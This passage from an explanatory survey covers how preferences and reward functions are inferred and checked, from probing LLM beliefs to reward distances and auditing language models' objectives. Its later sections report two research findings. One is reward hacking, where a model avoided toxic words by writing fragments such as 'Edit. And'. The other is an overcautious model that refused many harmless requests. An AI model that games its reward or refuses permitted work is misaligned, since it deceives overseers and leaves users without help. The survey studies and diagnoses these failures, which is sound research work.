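| Agreement with the assistant when a program acts on the encoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The researchers also examined the models' mistakes to test the first requirement. When the model with Bayesian teaching disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. For the model with oracle teaching, the figures were 48% and 26%. The model with Bayesian teaching also made more of its mistakes where the assistant rated the flights almost equally. Changing the order of the earlier rounds did not significantly affect either model, as Bayes' rule requires.

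To test the second requirement, Tsvilodub and colleagues used *probes*. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a simple formula that estimates something from those numbers, here the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs about the user. The probes worked best from the middle layers onwards. They recovered almost nothing from the untrained model, so they were not just detecting information that any language model would encode about the conversation.

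The third requirement needs an intervention because information can be present in a model without affecting its output. The researchers averaged the internal activity from 500 conversations in which the evidence strongly favoured one preference, such as a liking for high prices. They mixed this average into the model's activity during another conversation and checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, the new belief implied it should. The model with Bayesian teaching responded correctly 77% of the time, with equal weight given to cases that called for a change and cases that did not. Mixing in random numbers of the same size instead had almost no effect. The model with oracle teaching was close to chance, which suggests it made little use of the beliefs the probes had found in it.

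To test the fourth requirement, the researchers used the probes to read each model's beliefs and gave them to a program that calculates expected utility exactly. This raised agreement with the assistant by only 0.02 for the model with Bayesian teaching, so that model was already using its beliefs almost as well as possible. For the model with oracle teaching, it raised agreement by 0.09. Oracle teaching had therefore given the model less accurate beliefs, which it also did not fully use.

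Exchanging beliefs between the models supports this reading. When the researchers gave the weaker model the better model's beliefs, its rate of correct responses rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This is still well below 0.77, so better beliefs account for only part of the difference.

The match with Bayes' rule fails in several places. Changing the model's activity at a single layer and a single word did not affect its recommendations. The researchers had to change the activity across eight layers and 33 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) at once, which suggests that the model does not store its belief about the user in one place. In the upper layers, they could still read the belief with probes, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

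The model also appears to mix two methods of calculating its belief, and to be closer to the second. The first is to update after each round, as in the usual form of Bayes' rule, and the second is to combine all the rounds at once. Both would give the same answer under Bayes' rule. When the researchers restricted the flow of information so that the model could use only the first method, its agreement with the assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When it could use only the second, agreement fell to 0.68. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore consider the third and fourth requirements only partly met.

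The results concern one task with known answers. The researchers could use probes to find the model's beliefs about a user only because they knew what a perfect observer would believe, and they would not know this for the online shop.

### Preferences proposed in words

Another approach keeps the inferred preferences outside the model, as sentences that a person can read. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024), in *PREDICT*, had a language model propose such sentences and check them against behaviour, much as people seem to do when they guess which word someone is spelling with blocks. For a user who writes emails, the method works as follows:

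1. Write the email using the preferences inferred so far.
2. Compare the result with the user's own email. If they differ, propose preferences that would explain the difference.
3. Split each proposal into parts, such as "use emojis" and "use conditional expressions".
4. Write the email again with the new preferences, and repeat up to three times.
5. Score each preference against several of the user's earlier emails, from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms), and drop it if the average is below 0.25.

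The last step is a heuristic rule. Suppose a language model generates the preference "avoids tolls" for the traveller with two routes. It might rate each of the three mornings on the free route as somewhat confirming this (+1) and the morning on the toll road as strongly contradicting it (−2). The average is exactly 0.25, just high enough to keep the preference. If the traveller took the toll road on a fifth morning, the average would fall to −0.2 and the rule would drop the preference. Under the Boltzmann model, that fifth morning would only raise the estimated value of a minute from 29 to 36 cents, and the traveller would still prefer the free route.

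Like representativeness in the study of sweets, the score does not account for how likely the behaviour would be without the preference. Almost any email would therefore confirm "writes in complete sentences". The comparison in step 2 partly corrects for this, because the model proposes preferences only where the user's email differs from the one the model would have written.

A sentence can also be too vague to predict choices. "Prefers the free route but will sometimes pay to save time" describes the traveller well, but it would be equally true if, with the toll cut to $2, the traveller took the free route on 52% of mornings or on 5%.

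Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested their method on summaries and emails, with the language model GPT-4o simulating users who had set preferences. They compared the method with showing the model the user's earlier texts. In the table, a writing score of 0 means that the model had no information about the user, and 100 means that it had the user's true preferences. The last column shows how closely the wording of the inferred preferences matched that of the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and −0.5 means that the method produced no preferences.

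| Method | Summaries | Emails | Match with true preferences (summaries, emails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT | 72 | 75 | 0.27, 0.23 |
| PREDICT without splitting preferences | 73 | 74 | 0.15, 0.13 |
| Earlier texts only | 81 | 75 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| PREDICT and earlier texts | 89 | 93 | 0.26, 0.20 |

The first two rows show that inference can improve with little change in prediction. Splitting the preferences made almost no difference to the average quality of the writing, but it brought the stated preferences much closer to the true ones. Using earlier texts alone produced writing at least as good as using PREDICT's sentences, but gave the user no inferred preferences to read or correct. The measure of wording is rough, however. A model that infers "use hashtags for emphasis" may be nearly right about a user who wants summaries in the style of a tweet, but the two phrases have little in common.

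In a second test, simulated users crossed a small grid and picked up objects with a shape or colour they liked. The overlap between the inferred and true preferences was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match. Each user had four preferences, so a list of four with three right would score 0.6 and one with two right would score 0.33. Some errors were hard to avoid because users also picked up objects they did not care about if these lay on the shortest path. The description given to the language model did not show which objects were on the way, but an observer with a model of the user's route could have worked this out.

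The method used about six times as many tokens as a simpler version with one round of inference and no checking. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues did not test it on real people. GPT-4o both played the users and inferred their preferences, so those preferences may have been easier to infer than a real person's would be.

### Written profiles and records of clicks

Recommender systems usually represent a user's tastes as a list of numbers that people can't interpret. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, argue for written descriptions instead, partly because any language model can read them, while a list of numbers works only with the model that produced it.

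Until recently, it was unclear whether basing recommendations on written preferences reduced accuracy. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) described controlled comparisons between written preferences and traditional methods as very limited. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most studies since then have found written profiles about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate.

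*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared three ways to represent a user: a record of the items they had interacted with, a free-form description of their preferences, and a table of features that a language model extracted from the description. *Collaborative filtering*, the standard method for interaction records, recommends what people with similar records liked. It has little data on new users, for whom predictions from text were substantially better. These predictions remained competitive as the records grew.

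The table of features kept most of the text's predictive power. This matters for interpretability because a person can check a short table more easily than a page of prose, and can change one entry without affecting the others. Combining all three representations gave the best predictions, so the records of interactions contained information that the descriptions left out.

*DUET* (Chen, 2026) trains a language model to write profiles of users and items, rewarding wording that leads to better recommendations. The system beat strong alternatives on three real datasets. But a profile may be inaccurate, because the training rewards any wording that improves recommendations, even if the user would not recognise herself in it. For example, if "enjoys slow Scandinavian dramas" steers the recommender towards films that she watches for another reason, the training would not penalise the error.

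Accurate recommendations don't show that a profile captures what the user wants, because people do not always want what they engage with, as the audit of Twitter's ranking showed. A profile that predicted every click would include unwanted habits as well as the user's wishes, without distinguishing them. The user can at least read the profile and object to it.

### Predicting traders' decisions

Most of the tests so far used simulated users, whose choices follow from preferences that the researchers wrote down. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real decisions, reconstructed from the trades of 2,000 accounts on Polymarket, where people buy and sell shares in the outcomes of events. A share pays $1 if the outcome occurs and nothing otherwise.

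The models had to predict which outcome an account would end up backing in a given market and, as a separate task, whether the account would buy or sell in its next trade. The researchers gave the models the account's recent history, a profile that a language model had written from that history, or examples from other accounts. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the best model on both tasks, next to a baseline without history.

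| Information about the account | Outcome backed | Next trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 53% |
| Recent history | 71% | 75% |
| Written profile | 73% | 69% |
| Examples from other accounts | 71% | 69% |

Profiles helped the models most in predicting which outcome a trader backed, which depends on fairly stable habits. They helped less in predicting the next trade, because a summary leaves out the recent details that trade depends on. Randomly chosen profiles did worse than relevant ones on both tasks, so the benefit did not come merely from giving the models more text.

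Model strength mattered less than one might expect. With written profiles, Gemma 3 12B, a small model that anyone can download, predicted which outcome a person backed 71% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-5.4. Another small model was right 51% of the time with a profile and 59% with the recent history. Many of the errors occurred whichever kind of history the models received, which suggests that some decisions depended on factors missing from the records.

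Yang and colleagues used data only up to the end of 2025 because the number of trades rose sharply after that, perhaps as automated trading spread. Even before then, an account did not always represent one person, since several people may share an account, one person may have several, and a program may run some of them.

The researchers also warn that their labels describe what accounts did, not what anyone privately believed. They define an account's confidence as the share of its final holdings in its main outcome. Suppose a trader thinks a new tariff has a 10% chance of passing, and shares that pay $1 if it passes are on sale for 5 cents. She buys some because they are worth 10 cents to her, and holds nothing else in that market. Her confidence is then 1, the highest possible, although she thinks the tariff will probably fail.

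Another trader may buy the same shares as insurance, because the tariff would ruin her business. She hopes the tariff fails, but might pay 60 cents for a share even if she thought it had a 50% chance of passing. A model could learn from her past trades that she buys such shares and correctly predict her next purchase without representing her hope or her estimate. An observer who assumed that all traders want only to make money could infer beliefs from their trades, as economists did with tennis players' serves, but would wrongly conclude that this trader thinks the tariff is more likely than not to pass.

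## Inspecting and testing an inferred reward

Most people whose preferences an observer infers never write down what they want, so the observer has no true reward function for comparison and can test only what the inferred one implies. A wrong reward function can pass any of the usual tests, which are to predict actions left out of the inference, to predict behaviour after the environment changes, and to train a policy on the inferred reward and see how it behaves.

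### Three tests and what they miss

The easiest test of an inferred reward is whether it predicts actions left out of the fit. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked language models what a speaker would say about someone's cake, given how many stars the speaker privately gave it. From the answers they inferred how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and managing how the speaker comes across. On held-out answers, the mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, and even a perfect score would not show what a model values. For example, a reward equal to the log of the observed choice probabilities reproduces the traveller's 75/25 split perfectly, although it has no terms for tolls or time.

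Murthy and colleagues also made a more demanding check by changing the models' goal. When they instructed the models to be informative or to be kind, the inferred weights moved in the expected direction. This check requires setting the goal, so it is hard to apply to preferences that people already have.

Changing the environment exposes some errors that testing on held-out actions does not. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* of a user who prefers A to B and B to C. An agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. They also describe two reward functions on a small grid that have the same optimal path if every step succeeds. If the agent can slip, the optimal path under one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk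 of falling off a "cliff" with a penalty of 4.

Changing the environment once reveals only the errors in an inferred reward that affect choices in the new environment, and some errors remain undetected whatever the change. For example, a traveller who dislikes tolls and usually chooses the route they prefer makes the same choices at any toll as one who likes tolls and usually chooses against their own preference.

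Training a policy is a harsher test, because training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward function overrates. But someone has to judge the resulting behaviour, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function. Gleave and colleagues ran this test in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions from several kinds of synthetic data, trained new policies on them, and scored the policies by the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. They also used a changed maze, with the wall in a different place.

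| Source of the reward function | Score, original maze | Score, changed maze |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Examples labelled with their reward | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons of behaviour | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 |

In the changed maze, the policy trained on comparisons earned more true reward than the policy trained on the true reward itself. Training on the true reward must therefore have failed to find the best policy.

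Adversarial IRL trains a policy alongside the reward function, and those policies scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze. But the same reward functions failed when used to train new policies from scratch. They were apparently adequate where the first policies went and misleading elsewhere. A good policy produced during inference is therefore weak evidence for the reward function learned with it.

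### Distances between reward functions

If the true reward function is known, as in a benchmark, an observer can compare it directly with the inferred one. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out. Suppose two reward functions each score three routes:

| Scores for the three routes | Raw distance | Distance after standardising |
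|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) | 370 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0.02, 0.03) and (−0.01, −0.02, −0.03) | 0.07 | 1 |

The two rewards in the first pair rank the routes identically and those in the second pair rank them in opposite orders, but the raw distance is about 5,000 times larger for the first pair.

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, standardises the rewards in two steps. It first removes potential shaping, the terms that cancel over a journey:

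C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average is over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s, it lowers the first term and the average reward for leaving s equally, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

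distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC removes differences in scale and constant shifts as well as shaping, because correlation ignores scale and constant shifts. The EPIC distance between the two reward functions on the grid with the cliff is 0.27, even though they favour the same path when nobody slips.

The measured distance between two reward functions depends on which transitions the observer samples. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that matches the true one except near a single remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random movement, almost zero on an expert's and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Sampling more widely also has a drawback. EPIC includes transitions that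 cannot occur, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function may be inaccurate on these because they are so far from its training data.

STARC distances use the environment's real transition probabilities. One version standardises each reward by computing

c(s, a) = r(s, a) − V(s) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance that remains.

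The two drivers at the church illustrate this. The first dislikes the last stretch of the right-hand route, and the second dislikes the right-hand road itself. For both, the church is worth −17 under random driving, the average of −14 and −20. The table gives their standardised rewards for the two roads before and after the city builds the link from the right-hand road to the left-hand junction. The standardised rewards for the last stretches are zero.

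| | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 3 | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second driver | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

When the link opens, the STARC distance between the two reward functions rises from zero to its maximum. A STARC distance therefore applies only to the environment it was computed for. EPIC would give a distance above zero even before the link opened, because it depends on what each driver's reward would be if the right-hand road led elsewhere. This is useful if the roads may change, but EPIC also counts differences that may never matter.

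Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance between the inferred and true reward functions limits the loss from relying on the wrong one. Suppose the inferred reward rates a new policy at least as highly as the old one. The true reward lost by switching, as a share of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. The worst-case loss is also at least another constant times the distance, so a large distance means that some such switch would lose a lot of true reward. EPIC's bound instead compares the loss with the size of the numbers in the reward function, which shaping can increase without changing how policies rank.

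In 49,152 comparisons on small random MDPs, the correlation with the loss was 0.856 for this version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. On larger problems the distance has to be estimated, and the estimates can be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy was 0.90 instead of zero, while the estimated distance to its exact opposite was 1.71. The estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly.

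Outside benchmarks, there is rarely a true reward to compare an inferred one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward functions inferred by different methods and trusting those that several methods agree on. Agreement is better evidence if the methods make different assumptions, because methods that share a wrong assumption, such as too high a β, may all make the same mistake.

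### Rewards written as program code

Another way to check a reward function is to read it. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, infer reward functions in the form of Python programs:

1. A language model reads some demonstrations and writes several candidate programs.
2. Each program gets a score for how well it separates the expert's states from other states, using the same objective as adversarial IRL.
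3. The language model sees a high-scoring program and the states it misjudged, and rewrites it. The best programs survive, and this step repeats.
4. If necessary, a new policy learns from the best program, and its behaviour provides further examples of what the expert does not do.

GRACE was tested on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of simulated rooms where an agent follows instructions such as "open the door matching the key". Policies trained on GRACE's programs succeeded 71% of the time on average across the levels, compared with 47% for GAIL and 68% for policies trained on the true reward. GRACE used 8 demonstrations per level and GAIL used 2,000. Policies trained on GRACE's programs could outperform those trained on the true reward because the true reward is given only for success, while the programs also rewarded progress. On one level, this raised success from 39% to 100%. Testing a reward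 function by training a policy on it therefore measures how easy the function is to learn from as well as whether it is right.

GRACE also worked on simulated robots, using about 2,000 calls to a language model per task. Its rewards led to better policies than adversarial IRL did on three of the four robots, but to worse ones on the fourth, a humanoid with many more measurements to track.

Reading the code can reveal errors that the other tests miss. In one BabyAI level, the agent has to move a red ball and a blue ball into each other's rooms. Some of GRACE's programs rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where it dropped them. The policy test could not have exposed this mistake, because no policy learned the level, even when trained on the true reward. Similarly, a program for setting a phone timer gives full reward once the right digits are on the screen,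 even if the timer is not running. Someone reading the code can notice this and decide whether it is what the user wanted.

The comments in a program are a less reliable guide. In one program for a hopping robot, a comment describes a "strong bonus" when either of two measurements is negative, as it typically is for the expert, but the code does the reverse. It deducts 2.5 points if the first measurement is −1 and only 2 if it is +1. Policies trained on GRACE's rewards for this robot still scored about 2,100, close to the 2,212 of policies trained on the true reward, so nobody would have found the error by watching how well the policies behaved.

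Readable code partly makes up for the weakness of a heuristic search. Anyone can run the program on invented cases, and the results are equally informative however the program was found. But a reader can recognise a mistake only if they know what the demonstrator wanted, which is easy for a task with a written instruction and hard for a person's taste in homes or careers. The search also returns only one program, without showing how many others would have fitted the demonstrations equally well. GRACE keeps 20 candidates as it searches, so an observer could look for cases where the best of them give different answers, though programs derived from one another may share the same errors.

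### Auditing a language model's objective

An inferred reward is easier to check when the observed agent is an AI system, because its developers often know the reward used to train it. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained language models to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward, then tried to recover that reward from the models' behaviour.

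For each prompt, researchers took one completion from the trained model and one from the original, and treated the trained model's completion as preferred. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers from the model's internal representation of the text. They then approximated the posterior distribution over reward functions obtained by combining the Boltzmann rule with a Gaussian prior on the weights.

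The average inferred reward ranked the trained model's completion first 75% of the time for a model with about a billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. It was better at its main task, telling toxic from non-toxic text, and scored the non-toxic text higher in 83% of pairs for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed every time, which they interpret as reduced ambiguity about the reward. The five-round posterior was far narrower than the posterior from a single round, but it ranked pairs no more accurately (75.2% against 76.0%).

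A posterior narrows with more data even when the model behind it is wrong. For example, an observer who assumes too high a β for the traveller becomes more confident in the wrong value of a minute after observing more mornings.

The policy test gives stronger support for the later rounds. When the researchers trained the original model on the reward from the first round, it learned *reward hacking*, raising its score without doing what the reward was for. It avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. This difference would have been hard to predict from the accuracy on pairs.

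They also checked whether the posterior shows where the inferred reward is unreliable, by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The variance of the reward was higher for a completion of an altered prompt than for a normal completion in 86 to 88% of pairs, while the toxicity classifier was close to chance at telling them apart. They report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and how far a text lies from the training data. Such a correlation is largely to be expected, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the size of the features almost by construction. The variance can flag unfamiliar text, but it cannot reveal a wrong assumption that applies to familiar and unfamiliar text alike.

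### Finding reward hacking with contrastive IRL

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from how developers train language models. Training usually maximises a reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The best policy for that objective is

π_new(o | x) ∝ π_old(o | x) exp(βR(x, o))

where x is the prompt, o is the response and a weaker penalty means a higher β. This behavioural model has firmer support than any model of human choice, because it follows from the training objective, though real training may stop before it reaches the best policy. It implies that R is the log of π_new/π_old, divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. A response that became twice as likely during training therefore has a value of βR that is higher by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 than that of a response whose probability did not change.

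To find R without calculating these probabilities, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the original and train a network to pick out the trained model's. The probability of the set, if response i is the one from the trained model, is

π_new(i) × Π π_old(j) over the other responses = [π_new(i) / π_old(i)] × Π π_old(j) over all of them

The last product and the constant for the prompt are the same for every i, so both cancel. The probability that i came from the trained model is therefore exp(βR(i)) / Σ exp(βR(j)). A network that learns these probabilities has learned the reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

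Beigi and colleagues tested this *contrastive IRL* on models trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its detailed results contradict this.) They also trained new policies on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new policy's responses to the trained model's 48% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no overall preference. A method that learns directly from the pairs of responses, without inferring a reward, did slightly better, at 49.6%. The reason to infer a reward is therefore to inspect it rather than to reproduce the behaviour.

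One study split each of a reward model's scores into contributions from features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, found inside the reward model. It then flagged the features that added unusually much to the scores of a few hundred known examples of reward hacking. For a model that had learned to give long answers, it flagged 22 features. GPT-4o described what typically activated each one, and the descriptions fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

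An overcautious model refused 23.4% of harmless requests. After retraining with a penalty on the flagged features, it refused only 8.2% of them, and it refused slightly more of the harmful requests than before. This supports the diagnosis, because penalising the wrong features should not have had such a specific effect. But the method can find only kinds of hacking that someone has already recognised and collected examples of.

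In these experiments, an accurate inference has to include the reward's faults. If a reward model favours long answers, the inferred reward should too. Identifying this as a fault takes a separate judgement, as it does with people's mistakes. A good match with a known training reward is weak evidence of how well a method would work on people, since nobody can derive a person's behavioural model from the procedure that trained her.

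### Readable rewards and readable inferences

A person can read a program from GRACE without being able to follow how the demonstrations led to it. The language model writes a reason for each rewrite, but the comment about the hopping robot shows that these explanations can contradict the code. The Alignment Auditor's inference is easier to read than its reward. The prior, likelihood and updates fit on a page, and a critic can dispute each of them, but the reward is a list of weights on numbers inside a neural network.

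A reward can be hard to interpret even when its components have familiar names. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) represents what an agent wants as weights on named values. The method also learns from data what each value means in a given setting, so a reader who sees a large weight on "safety" would still have to check what counts as safe under the learned definition. In the paper's simulated road network, the values are correlated, which makes it harder to tell which of them a driver is following.

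People need to be able to read a reward function to correct it, and to follow the inference to check that the evidence supports it. The traveller's figure of 29 cents a minute allows both, and anyone can redo the calculation to see how another morning would change it. With GRACE, nobody could work out in advance how a ninth demonstration would change one of the programs.
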